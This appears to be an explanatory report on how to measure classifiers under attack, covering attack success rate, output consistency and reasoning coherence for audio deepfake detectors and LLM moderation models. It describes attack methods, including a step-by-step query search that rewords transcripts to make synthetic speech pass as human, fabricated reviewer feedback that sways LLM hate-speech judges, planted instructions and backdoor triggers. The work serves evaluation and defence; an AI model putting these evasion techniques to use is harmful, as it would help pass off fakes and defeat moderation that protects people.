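# Attack success rate, output consistency and reasoning coherence as measures of classifiers under attack

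## Classifiers that give reasons, and how they are attacked

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and everything else. An audio deepfake detector sorts recordings into human speech and machine-made speech, which papers in the field call "bona fide" and "spoof". Most classifiers output a label, perhaps with a probability, but no reasons. Developers now also build classifiers from language models, which can write a few hundred words about the input before giving a label. A reasoning classifier is a model that writes reasons and then gives one label from a fixed set. The reasons are its reasoning trace, and the final label is its verdict.

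An attack on a reasoning classifier can change the verdict, the reasoning trace or both. Researchers therefore report how often the attack makes the verdict wrong, how stable the verdict is, and how often the reasons support it. Under the same attack, a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What the reasons add

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the two designs in content moderation. A traditional moderation classifier is trained on thousands of labelled posts and has to infer the boundary between allowed and forbidden content from them, without access to the platform's written policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read the policy together with the post and output their reasoning along with a conclusion. A platform can therefore change its policy without retraining the model, and its staff can read how the model applied a rule. However,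 these models take more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

A reasoning trace can influence the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model produces text piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them, and then answers "violation" or "non-violation". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026) reverses this order, obtaining the model's moderation decision first and then requesting, in a further message, a two- or three-sentence justification with quotations from the policy. That justification may help a reader, but it cannot have shaped the decision, so a system of this sort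 falls outside the definition above. Even when the reasons come first, the verdict may not follow from them, since a model can list five signs of a synthetic voice and then answer "real".

A reasoning trace is meant to make a classifier's decisions explainable. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes explainability, which means understanding why a system reached a decision without necessarily looking inside it, from interpretability, which means looking inside the system to see what processes produced the decision. The review rates explainability as the most useful property for the person using a detector, and interpretability as more useful to developers.

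A forensic examiner needs a classifier to give reasons because somebody will ask what in the recording points to forgery. *Look Before You Judge* (2026), a paper on manipulated images, argues that reliable forensic analysis takes more than a binary verdict, and that a system should gather specific evidence before it judges instead of composing an explanation afterwards. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) requires a detailed explanation of every image for forensic analysts, researchers and expert moderators, covering cues such as unnatural shadows or inconsistent boundaries, and a short one for lay users.

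Courts have begun to take up the same problem. A proposed US rule of evidence would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability tests for expert testimony. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* contains the text. The responsible committee sent the proposal back for revision in June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

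In moderation, explanations have a wider audience. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small moderation model that outputs only labels, lists explanations first in its future work and says that moderators, policy-makers and people whose posts are reviewed need them. The form of the explanation seems to matter a good deal. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations cut professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%, while generic ones left speed unchanged and moderators often ignored them.

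All these uses depend on the reasons being related to both the input and the verdict, and an attack can weaken that relation.

### What counts as an attack

An attack is a deliberate change to a classifier's input, meant to cause a wrong verdict without changing the true label. Adding rain sounds to a synthetic recording does not turn it into human speech, so a detector that calls the clean recording fake and the rainy one real has made an error. If the change also altered the true label, a new verdict would be correct and would reveal no weakness. Keeping the label the same is easy in deepfake detection, because a machine-made recording is fake whatever it contains. It is harder in hate speech detection, because swapping one word can make a hateful sentence harmless.

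An attack family is a group of attacks that change the input in the same kind of way, such as by adding noise or rewording. Attacks also differ in how the attacker finds the change, and this has a large effect on the results.

The simplest method is fixed corruption, in which the attacker picks an alteration in advance and applies it without looking at the classifier's response. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLAD*, tested seven such alterations on audio deepfake detectors: noise, volume control, fading, time stretching, resampling, time shifting and echo. None requires any knowledge of the detector or of machine learning, yet the share of fakes that a detector accepted as real rose as high as 36.69% under volume control and 51.28% under added noise. The volume result reflects worse on the detectors, because loudness should have no bearing on whether a voice is human.

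The alternative is to search. The attacker tries a change, sends the result to the classifier, reads the score, and uses it to choose the next change. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, built an attack of this sort that never touches the sound directly. It edits the words that a speech synthesiser is going to read out, and it runs as follows:

1. Delete each word of the transcript in turn, synthesise the shortened sentence, and ask the detector how likely the recording is to be human. The words whose removal raises that probability most go to the top of the list.
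2. Starting from the top, try replacements for each word. Synthesise every candidate sentence, query the detector again, and keep the replacement that raises the "human" probability furthest.
3. Accept a replacement only if it has the same part of speech as the original word and if the new sentence stays close in meaning, as measured by a separate language model.

For a twelve-word sentence, the attacker must make twelve queries before trying any replacements. The attacker needs only the detector's scores, not access to its inner workings. In one of the team's early examples, changing "successful" to "good" in a sentence about an actor raised a detector's "human" probability from 3.6% to 80.5%.

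The same work gives a rough idea of how much the search strengthens the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced one random word with a synonym, the detector AASIST-2 misclassified up to 5.7% of the samples. With four voices from the synthesiser Kokoro, the full search reversed between 58.0% and 67.1% of the verdicts that had been correct. The comparison is imperfect because the search may change several words and the random test changed only one, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the number of words alone.

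An attacker who can see inside the model can search even more efficiently by computing which tiny changes to the waveform push the score in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks of this type with ordinary alterations on twelve detectors. It uses AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording, so 0.5 is chance. For detectors working on raw audio, the average AUC was 0.75 on clean recordings and 0.52, close to chance, with added noise. Under projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation attack, it fell to 0.09, which means the detectors usually ranked real recordings as more suspicious than fakes.

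Acoustic attacks can use search instead of a fixed corruption, and rewording can be done without search, as in a random synonym swap. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a tool that automatically searches for chains of audio transformations that fool a detector while preserving speech quality.

Conversational pressure targets a classifier through the exchange around the content, without changing the content itself. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether a post was hateful, then sent them fabricated feedback from a supposed human reviewer who disagreed. On one dataset, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 83.88% to 80.54% under plain contradiction, and to 63.37% under a rebuttal that combined a shifted definition of hate with a made-up rationale. Prompting the models to reason explicitly reduced the damage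 but did not eliminate it. This attack is possible only if the classifier accepts feedback and can revise its verdict, as in moderation systems that pair a model with human reviewers.

### SARA, a test of five audio models

SARA (Shift Analysis of Reasoning in Audio) is a framework that Nguyen, Fleming and Le published in 2026 for examining how attacks affect the reasoning of audio deepfake detectors. The study covers five detectors, all audio language models, which take both sound and text as input: Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-multimodal, Gemma 3n, Granite 3.3 and Audio Flamingo 3. All are open models from 2024 or 2025 and small by current standards. Each model runs in two modes, giving either only a label or its reasons followed by a label, so the study can also show how writing reasons affects accuracy.

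The data come from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of human and synthetic speech. The part that SARA uses contains over 121,000 utterances from 17 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems, by the count of Uddin and colleagues. In the reasoning mode, the prompt tells the model to comment on six aspects of the speech before concluding:

- prosody, meaning tone, pitch and cadence
- disfluency, meaning pauses and filler words
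- speed
- speaking style, including accent and articulation
- liveliness, for instance whether breathing is audible
- recording quality, including background and microphone noise

The models learned this format from about 25,000 example traces, nine in ten of which were for fake recordings. Qwen2-Audio generated these traces over several rounds of retraining on its own output. The researchers acknowledge that this may favour Qwen2-Audio over the other models, which had to learn to reason in its style.

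SARA uses two attack families. The acoustic family has three recipes adapted from Wu and colleagues, with settings drawn at random from preset ranges. The first adds white noise or everyday sounds such as wind and footsteps. The second stretches or compresses the recording by up to 10%, or shifts it in time by up to two seconds. The third changes the volume, fades the sound in or out, or adds an echo. The linguistic family uses the rewording search of Nguyen and colleagues, and Kokoro converts the sentences to speech in four voices (American and British, female and male). The acoustic attacks are fixed corruptions while the linguistic attack is a search, which complicates any comparison between them.

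Audio language models may be sensitive to wording. *Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues that, after ordinary fine-tuning, these models tend to rely on what a speaker says and underuse the acoustic evidence.

The table gives accuracies on unattacked recordings for the four models whose results the study breaks down by recipe and voice. The figures for the Kokoro voices are averages calculated here from the study's results for each voice.

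| Model | ASVspoof 2019, label only | ASVspoof 2019, reasons first | Kokoro voices, label only | Kokoro voices, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 99.1% | 97.1% | 67.5% | 98.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94.4% | 88.8% | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 99.8% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| Granite 3.3 | 99.9% | 82.1% | 35.8% | 83.6% |

On ASVspoof 2019, all four models did worse when they had to write reasons, and Gemma 3n lost more than 22 percentage points. If the test recordings contain fakes in the same proportion as the training traces, always answering "fake" would score about 90%, which is higher than the scores of three of the four models with reasons. On the Kokoro voices, where every recording is fake, the models mostly did better with reasons. Granite 3.3 identified 0.5% of the recordings in the American female voice as fake without reasons and 97.4% with them.

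The effect of giving reasons on Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy varied with the test set. On ASVspoof 2021, a later collection outside the training data, its accuracy was 93.2% without reasons and 93.8% with them. On In The Wild, another outside dataset, its accuracy dropped from 62.3% without reasons to 40.0% with them. The effect of reasoning on clean accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the recordings, so an attack starts from a different baseline in each case.

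### One recording, before and after

Suppose a synthetic voice says "She spoke clearly." This sentence and its reworded version come from SARA's illustration of the attack. The traces below are invented in the style of the study's samples.

The model first processes the clean recording. Its trace lists flat pitch, no filler words, an unusually slow pace and no audible breathing as signs of a synthesiser, and the model correctly labels the recording "fake". The attacker then runs the search, which selects the sentence "She spoke flawlessly." Kokoro generates the new sentence in the same voice, and the model, without access to its earlier answer, labels this recording "real".

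The trace before this wrong verdict could take at least two forms. It might describe natural prosody, a calm speaker and a clean recording, all typical of a person in a neutral mood. Or it might still cite the flat pitch and the missing breath as signs of a machine, but end with "real".

Attack success rate is based on whether the attack turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and output consistency is based on whether the verdict stayed the same. For this recording the two measures agree, since the attack succeeded and the verdict changed. They differ when the model was wrong before the attack, because a verdict of "real" both before and after is consistent but wrong both times.

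Attack success rate and output consistency don't distinguish the two possible traces, but coherence does, because it measures whether the reasons support the verdict that follows them. In the first trace, the reasons make a fluent case for the wrong answer and give an examiner no cue to doubt it. In the second, the reasons contradict the verdict, and a careful examiner would probably play the recording again.

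## Attack success rate: what is counted and what it is divided by

An attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction, and researchers differ over which cases go in the numerator and which inputs in the denominator. Each input gets one verdict before the attack and one after it, and each verdict is right or wrong, so four counts are enough to express every version of the rate. The table gives invented counts for a detector that classifies 1,000 synthetic recordings before and after an attack.

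| Verdict before | Verdict after | Symbol | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | RR | 600 |
| right | wrong | RW | 200 |
| wrong | right | WR | 50 |
| wrong | wrong | WW | 150 |

The detector labelled 800 clean recordings correctly, so its original accuracy (OC) is 80%. After the attack it labelled 650 (600 + 50) correctly, so its accuracy under attack (AUA) is 65%. Only the 200 recordings in the RW row are gains for the attacker. In the WR row the alteration corrected a mistake, and in the WW row the detector was already wrong before the attack.

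### Four rates under one name

At least four different fractions go by the name of attack success rate. N is the total number of inputs.

| What counts as a success, and out of what | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A right verdict turns wrong, out of all originally right verdicts | RW / (RR + RW) | 25% |
| A right verdict turns wrong, out of all inputs | RW / N | 20% |
| Any wrong verdict under attack, out of all inputs | (RW + WW) / N | 35% |
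| The attacker's chosen label, out of inputs with a different true label | (RW + WW) / N in this example | 35% |

ASR on its own refers here to the 25% version. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, use it for language models that sort emails, comments and reviews, because it separates the attack's effect from the model's baseline accuracy. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio input of models that combine three kinds of input, gives the same formula for much the same reason. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar image recognition, other papers have called this fraction the fooling rate or the error rate.

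The 20% version equals OC times ASR. It is the share of the whole test set that the attack spoiled.

The any-error version doesn't use the clean verdicts. In SecML-Torch, a library for testing models, the AttackSuccessRate class (*Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification*) returns one minus the accuracy on the attacked inputs. By that formula, an attack that changed nothing would score 20% on the detector above, because the detector gets 200 clean recordings wrong.

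Attack success rates for a chosen label are common in research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger in the input. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) counts how often the trigger produces the attacker's label, using only inputs whose true class is something else. SecML-Torch also offers a chosen-label rate, but divides by the number of all inputs it receives, so correct classifications can count as successes. If the chosen label is "real" and the test set is half human and half synthetic recordings, a flawless detector under no attack would have an attack success rate of 50%.

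In the example, every recording is fake and there are only two labels, so a wrong verdict is always the one the attacker wants, and the last two rows of the table agree. With more labels, the two rows can differ. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that pick an option or give a rating without writing reasons. It reports a "flip" rate for any error and a "target" rate for the attacker's chosen answer, both out of the inputs the model originally got right. When the task was to rate the state of a robot arm, planted instructions made 70.6% of the correct ratings by a model called Jev wrong, but none of them changed to the rating the attacker had asked for. The attack would therefore serve only an attacker who was satisfied with any wrong rating.

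All four formulas also assume that the attack has left the true label unchanged, as the definition of an attack requires. They therefore merge two errors that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. In one, the verdict disagrees with the true label of the original input, and in the other, it disagrees with the true label of the altered input. The two nearly always coincide for tiny changes to an image, but often do not for reworded text. Lan and colleagues had two outside language models answer each edited question without seeing the reference answer, and counted a success only if both still arrived at that answer. Over 1,332 samples, this check cut Jev's ASR from 69.7% to 36.6%. On NevIR, a test of finding the relevant passage when negation matters, ASR fell from 98.0% to 20.4%, so most of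 the apparent successes on that test were probably edits that had changed the question.

### Working out ASR from two accuracies

A reader who has OC and AUA can often calculate ASR. In terms of the four counts:

- OC = (RR + RW) / N
- AUA = (RR + WR) / N
- OC − AUA = (RW − WR) / N

Dividing the last line by OC gives:

(OC − AUA) / OC = (RW − WR) / (RR + RW) = ASR − WR / (RR + RW)

The final term disappears only if WR is zero, meaning every originally wrong verdict stays wrong. In that case, ASR = (OC − AUA) / OC.

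Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the same relation as AUA = OC × (1 − ASR). Their design guarantees the condition because they attack only the images the model classifies correctly and count all others as wrong. Search attacks usually work this way too, since an attacker has no reason to use queries on an input the model already gets wrong. TextAttack, the toolkit used for the rewording search in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, has separate result classes for skipped, successful and failed attacks.

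In that 2025 study, Nguyen and colleagues report an OC of 95.1% and an AUA of 39.9% for the detector AASIST-2 and a British male Kokoro voice. The formula gives (95.1 − 39.9) / 95.1 = 58.0%, which matches the printed ASR of 58.1% within rounding. This shows that the study divides by OC, although it describes ASR as a percentage "out of the tested transcripts", which sounds like division by all inputs and would have given 55.2%.

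Of the 27 combinations of open-source detector and voice in the study, 26 fit the formula to within about 0.1 points. The exception is CLAD with an American male voice, where an OC of 83.3% and an AUA of 43.3% imply an ASR of 48.0%, but the table lists 56.6%. Either one of the three numbers is a misprint, or the attack accidentally changed the detector's answer from wrong to right on about 7% of the recordings. A misprint seems more likely because the other 26 combinations fit so well.

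Each test of a commercial detector used 100 recordings, so the percentage recognised is also the number recognised. One detector recognised 95 of 100 fakes made with OpenAI's speech synthesiser before the attack and 32 after it. It lost 63 of its 95 correct verdicts, which gives the reported 66.3%.

The formula gives too low a figure when wrong verdicts can become right. For the invented detector it gives (80 − 65) / 80 = 18.75% instead of 25%, because the 50 accidental corrections offset 50 of the 200 successes. *DecisionRobust* contains a real case. GLiNER2.5, a small model, gave 70 correct answers (49.6%) before 141 text edits and 66 (46.8%) after them. The formula gives 4 / 70 = 5.7%, but the printed ASR is 11.4%, or 8 of 70. The edits must therefore have turned 8 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, so the formula counts only half of the successes. Another model in the benchmark,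 GEV-26B, was slightly more accurate on altered images than on clean ones, so the formula would give it a negative success rate.

The risk is greatest with fixed corruptions such as added noise, which researchers can apply to every recording, whether or not the model had classified it correctly. *SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) reports OC and ASR for its acoustic attacks, but not AUA. Gemma 3n with reasons got 22.7% of its verdicts wrong before the attacks, and OC and ASR don't show how many of those errors the noise corrected. A reader can therefore set a lower limit on its AUA but can't calculate the exact value.

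### Small and empty denominators

Dividing by the number of originally correct inputs is a problem when that number is very small. In SARA's rewording test, some models that give no reasons classified nearly every clean recording in certain voices as "real". The table shows the four cases with an OC of 4% or less and, for comparison, two where the model did well on clean recordings. The last column, calculated for this report, is OC times ASR.

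| Model (label only) and voice | OC | Printed ASR | Verdicts turned wrong, per 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, American female | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Granite 3.3, American female | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3n, American female | 3.1% | 100% | 3.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, British female | 4.0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3n, British female | 94.7% | 62.3% | 59.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, British male | 91.3% | 84.8% | 77.4 |

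Gemma 3n's ASR was highest on the American female voice, at 100%, but its accuracy there was only 3.1% before the attack, so it could fall by at most 3.1 points. On the British female voice, the ASR was lower, at 62.3%, but accuracy fell by 59 points.

In the top row, Audio Flamingo 3 recognised none of the clean recordings in that voice as fake, so the attack had no correct verdict to overturn. ASR is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so the printed 100% cannot be a rate of successful attacks. SARA does not give a formula for ASR. The any-error formula would give 100% if every verdict stayed wrong under attack, but that figure would reflect the model's failure on clean speech rather than any effect of the attack. Lan and colleagues print a dash where a model has no eligible inputs, which is the better practice.

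A small denominator also makes the rate imprecise. If all k eligible attacks succeed, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.025 raised to the power 1/k. The table shows 100% for both Granite 3.3 and Gemma 3n, but SARA does not give the number of recordings behind each cell. If there were 1,000 per voice, Granite 3.3 would have had five correct verdicts, and five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. Gemma 3n would have had 31 successes in 31 attempts, which gives a lower limit of 89%. *DecisionRobust* has a group of only three security incidents, and its injection results for six models on that group are two rates of 100%, three of 0% and a dash. One changed answer in that group can move the rate by 33 points or more.

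These cells also affect the averages. Across five models and four voices, SARA reports a mean ASR of 71.75% without reasons and 61.73% with them. This averaging gives each combination of model and voice equal weight, however few verdicts the model originally got right, and counts the undefined cell as 100%. A pooled rate is instead the share of all originally correct recordings that the attack reversed. Assuming equal numbers of recordings per cell and the usual definition of ASR, the pooled rates calculated here are 56.2% without reasons and 57.3% with them. Pooling therefore removes the apparent 10-point benefit of writing reasons and leaves the rate with reasons about one point higher. SARA's own significance test also gave little support to the 10-point difference (p = 0.27).

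The plain mean weights each model and voice equally, while the pooled rate weights each correct verdict equally. Either average is acceptable, but a conclusion that depends on which one is used is weak.

### Outputs without a verdict

A language model may refuse to answer, or write something from which no label can be read. A reasoning classifier can also fail to give a label when a long trace reaches the length limit before the model reaches a verdict. SARA's prompt asks for the verdict between dollar signs, so a trace that stops early has no marked verdict to read.

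Suppose a detector labels 100 clean recordings correctly and, after an attack, labels 60 of them correctly, labels 20 incorrectly and refuses to label the other 20. ASR is 20% if refusals count as resisting the attack, 25% (20 / 80) if they are excluded, and 40% if they count as successes for the attacker.

How to count outputs that contain no verdict depends on what happens to the input next. Some moderation systems might publish a post whenever the classifier returns no verdict, so a refusal would help the attacker as much as a pass. A system that sends such posts to a human reviewer loses time but makes no error. Dropping refusals is risky in a comparison, because an attack that mostly produces gibberish would look weak.

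Lan and colleagues exclude invalid responses and tasks that a model doesn't support, but they print the number of valid pairs, so a reader can see how much is missing. For one small model, Laya-Multi, 110 of the 141 text edits remain, and it answers 58 of them correctly, for an AUA of 52.7%. Over the full set, its AUA would be 41% if the 31 missing answers were all wrong and 63% if they were all right. Most of the other models in that test have no missing answers, so the exclusion doesn't change their scores.

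### Separate rates for each class

Nguyen and colleagues attacked only synthetic speech, so their ASR covers only that class. It measures how easily an attacker can pass off a fake voice as human. It does not measure the reverse attack, in which somebody alters a genuine recording to make it look fake, perhaps to discredit evidence.

When a test set contains both classes, a single ASR can hide a total failure on the smaller one. Suppose a detector correctly labels all of 900 fake recordings and 80 of 100 genuine ones, and added noise then makes it call everything fake. The attack reverses all 80 correct verdicts on genuine speech (an ASR of 100%) and none of the 900 on fakes (0%), but the pooled ASR is only 80 / 980, or about 8%. AUA also hides the failure, because it is still 90%. *SAIPAS* calculates a rate for each class and then takes the mean, which would be 50% here. That would alert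 a reader to a problem, but only the two separate rates show which class failed.

The proportions in this example are close to those of SARA's training traces. The study's clean results also suggest that errors are unevenly distributed between the classes. It reports an F1 score for each class, which combines missed cases and false alarms. When Gemma 3n and Granite 3.3 had to write reasons, their F1 scores hardly changed for fake recordings but dropped by 17.6 and 21.0 points for genuine speech. An acoustic ASR pooled over such data would mostly reflect the results for fake recordings.

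### Subtracting the rate without an attack

A model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen label without any attack, and a success rate that counts that label includes those cases. *ReShift* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two rates for backdoors in models that reason about images. ASR is the share of inputs with the trigger that yield the attacker's answer, and ASR-C is the share of clean inputs that yield it by mistake. For an earlier attack, BadVision, ASR was 45% and ASR-C was 17% on a set of science questions.

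The paper lists the two figures side by side and does not combine them. The simplest correction is to subtract, which leaves 28 percentage points that the trigger may have caused. But the classifier would have given the attacker's answer on 17% of the inputs without the trigger, so the trigger could not have caused the answer on those. Dividing by the remaining 83% gives 28 / 83, or 34%. This assumes that the trigger never changes the attacker's answer to a different one, and that the clean and triggered inputs are comparable.

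For a detector tested only on fakes, this correction gives the same formula as the one from OC and AUA. The attacker wants the label "real", which the detector gives at a rate of 1 − OC without an attack and 1 − AUA under attack. The increase is OC − AUA out of a possible OC, so the corrected rate is (OC − AUA) / OC. Both formulas also require that every fake labelled "real" without an attack is still labelled "real" under attack.

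A model can also make errors without an attack if its answers to the same input vary. Lan and colleagues sent Jev each unchanged request eight more times. Of the 30 security incidents that Jev had first judged correctly, it misjudged 10% in at least one repeat, while the attacks together succeeded on 26.7%. Some of that 26.7% may be ordinary variation, so the net effect of the attacks on this task is uncertain.

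### What ASR and AUA each leave out

ASR separates a model's vulnerability to attack from its skill, which AUA does not. A weak model has few correct verdicts to lose, so its AUA is low however well it resists attacks. In SARA's rewording results, the pooled ASR was almost identical with and without reasons, so each correct verdict was about as easy to overturn in both modes. If wrong verdicts stayed wrong, the average AUA was still about 10 points higher with reasons (37% against 27%, by the same calculation as the pooled rates above). That gain comes from higher accuracy on clean Kokoro recordings, where the average OC was 86% with reasons and 62% without.

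AUA is closer to what users experience, because they want the right answer and care little whether a wrong one comes from an attack or from the model's own weakness. By ASR, GLiNER2.5 is the most robust of the 30 models that Lan and colleagues tested on edited text. By AUA it ranks 26th, with 46.8%, while the best model, OpenAI Decisions, has 77.9%. GLiNER2.5 kept most of its correct answers under attack, but it had so few to begin with that its robustness is not a good reason to choose it. The two models were also correct on different inputs, so their ASRs are calculated over different sets of inputs.

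AUA measures accuracy when attackers alter every input, a situation few users face. If attackers alter a share p of the inputs, and these are no harder than the rest, the expected accuracy is (1 − p) × OC + p × AUA. The commercial detector that fell from 95% to 32% would recognise 88.7% of fakes if attackers altered one in ten of them. A platform with little hostile traffic might accept that, but a bank that uses the detector to stop fraud has to expect a rate much closer to 32%.

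The strongest reason to print OC, AUA and ASR together is algebraic. With the number of inputs N, they determine all four transitions:

1. RR + RW = N × OC
2. RW = ASR × N × OC, and subtracting this from the first line gives RR
3. WR = N × AUA − RR
4. WW is whatever remains of N

Under attack, 62 of GLiNER2.5's answers stayed right, 8 turned wrong, 4 turned right and 67 stayed wrong. A reader can use these four counts to calculate any of the rates above that don't depend on a particular label or class, with a margin of error for each. If any count is missing, the reader has to make a further assumption. OC and AUA alone give only the net change, and OC and ASR alone give no information about WR.

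Percentages with one decimal place identify the exact counts only up to about 1,000 inputs, so larger studies need to publish the counts themselves. A test with both classes requires eight counts, four for each class, plus the number of outputs without a verdict.

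## Output consistency: what is compared with what

Output consistency is the share of inputs that get the same verdict before and after an attack, whether that verdict is right or wrong. The rest is the flip rate. In the example of 1,000 synthetic recordings, 600 verdicts stayed right and 150 stayed wrong, so output consistency is 75% and the flip rate is 25%. The ASR is also 25%, but this is a coincidence, since the ASR is 200 out of 800 and the flip rate is 250 out of 1,000.

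Papers also use "consistency" when comparing outputs across repeated runs on one input, several wordings of one input, or successive rounds of a conversation. The table gives a simple formula for each. The overall figure is the average over all inputs.

| Comparison | Score for one input |
|---|---|
| Clean and attacked verdict | 1 if the two verdicts match, otherwise 0 |
| K repeated runs on the same input | matching pairs of runs / (K(K − 1) / 2) |
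| m paraphrases or close variants | matching pairs of variants / (m(m − 1) / 2) |
| R further rounds of one conversation | 1 if the verdict after every round matches the first, otherwise 0 |

Other formulas are in use and can give very different results. Suppose a detector labels four versions of a sentence "fake", "fake", "fake" and "real". Three of the six pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 50%. The share of verdicts that agree with the majority is 75%, and a rule that all four must match gives 0%.

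The abbreviation OC can also be mistaken for output consistency. SARA, by Nguyen and colleagues, reports OC beside ASR and uses it to mean original accuracy, as does the 2025 rewording study by Nguyen and colleagues. One row for Phi-4-multimodal has an OC of 100% and an ASR of 5.6%. If OC meant output consistency, the attack would have changed no verdicts and also made 5.6% of the correct ones wrong, which is impossible.

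Most rows contain no such warning. For Audio Flamingo 3 without reasons, OC is 94.5% and the average ASR under acoustic attacks is 25.6%. The attacks therefore made 24.2% of all verdicts wrong (94.5% × 25.6%), so output consistency was at most 75.8%. A reader could easily misread the OC figure to mean that the attacks changed only 5.5% of the verdicts.

### How consistency relates to attack success

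With two labels, a verdict that changes must go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Output consistency therefore follows from the four transitions, or from the three rates that determine them:

output consistency = (RR + WW) / N = 1 + OC − AUA − 2 × OC × ASR

For the invented detector this gives 1 + 0.80 − 0.65 − 2 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.75.

The accuracies before and after an attack (OC and AUA) only give a range for consistency, from |OC + AUA − 1| to 1 − |OC − AUA|. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of 1,000 recordings both before and after an attack. If the attack changed no verdicts, consistency is 100% and ASR is 0%. But the attack may have made 100 right verdicts wrong and all 100 wrong verdicts right. Consistency is then 80% and ASR is 11.1% (100 / 900), although accuracy is still 90%.

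With three or more labels, a wrong verdict can also change to a different wrong one, which lowers consistency without affecting accuracy or ASR. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports two models with flip rates of about 19.5% under the same kind of rewording. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 points for GPT-4.1-Nano. The study concludes that GPT-4.1-Nano lost more correct answers while Qwen more often moved between wrong ones, which may be true but doesn't follow from these figures. Qwen could have lost between 6 and 12.75 points' worth of correct answers and GPT-4.1-Nano between 8 and 13.75. Qwen's accuracy could also have fallen less because more of its wrong answers changed to correct ones by accident.

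Separate flip rates for right and wrong answers remove much of this ambiguity. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports both, as "%Flp(OC)" and "%Flp(OW)". Here OC has yet another meaning, "originally correct", and OW means "originally wrong". %Flp(OC) is the same as ASR, because any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. The overall flip rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of right and wrong answers.

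The attacks edit a question to lower the confidence that a model states in words, and changed answers are a side effect. The main experiment covers two old models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, on three question sets with four ways of asking for confidence. Averaged over the 24 combinations, an attack that replaces the most influential words with synonyms changed 22.2% of the originally correct answers and 34.9% of the originally wrong ones. A cruder attack that randomly substitutes, swaps or removes words changed 42.0% of the correct answers and 74.0% of the wrong ones.

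Wrong answers were easier to change than right ones, probably because models are less sure of them. Attack success rate doesn't count changes to answers that were already wrong, and with several answer options, many of these changes would be to another wrong answer.

Like SARA's mean ASR, these averages weight every combination equally, no matter how few answers were correct before the attack. For Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on the TruthfulQA questions, the four attacks flip 14.3%, 85.7%, 28.6% and 100% of correct answers. These rates are all multiples of one seventh and, together with the rates for wrong answers, are consistent with a sample of 200 questions of which the model got only seven right.

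### The classifier that never changes its mind

A program that answers "fake" to everything has 100% output consistency, 0% ASR and 50% accuracy on a test set that is half human and half synthetic speech. Its answer doesn't depend on the input, so no attack can make a correct verdict wrong.

*ACTS* (2026), a benchmark on identifying ciphers, includes a heuristic classifier that uses only file size. None of its verdicts changed when the testers changed bytes or added 16 zeros at the start or end. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, was much more accurate but changed 76.1% of its verdicts when the zeros were added at the start. *ACTS* calls the heuristic "robustly wrong". The heuristic's stability also depended on the attack, because manipulating the file size changed 100% of its verdicts.

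SARA may contain a similar case. If Audio Flamingo 3 without reasons kept labeling every recording in the American female voice "real" under attack, its output consistency for that voice was 100%, the same as its reported ASR.

### Agreement by chance

Two sets of verdicts can match often simply because one label is common. If a detector says "fake" 90% of the time before and after an attack, and the two sets of verdicts are otherwise unrelated, they will still match on 82% of the recordings (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

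kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The invented detector labeled 80% of the recordings "fake" before the attack and 65% after it. The expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59%, so an output consistency of 75% gives a kappa of only 0.39. For a classifier that labels every recording "fake", both observed and expected agreement are 100%, and kappa is 0 / 0. Kappa should be undefined in this case, because the verdicts provide no evidence that the classifier responds to its input.

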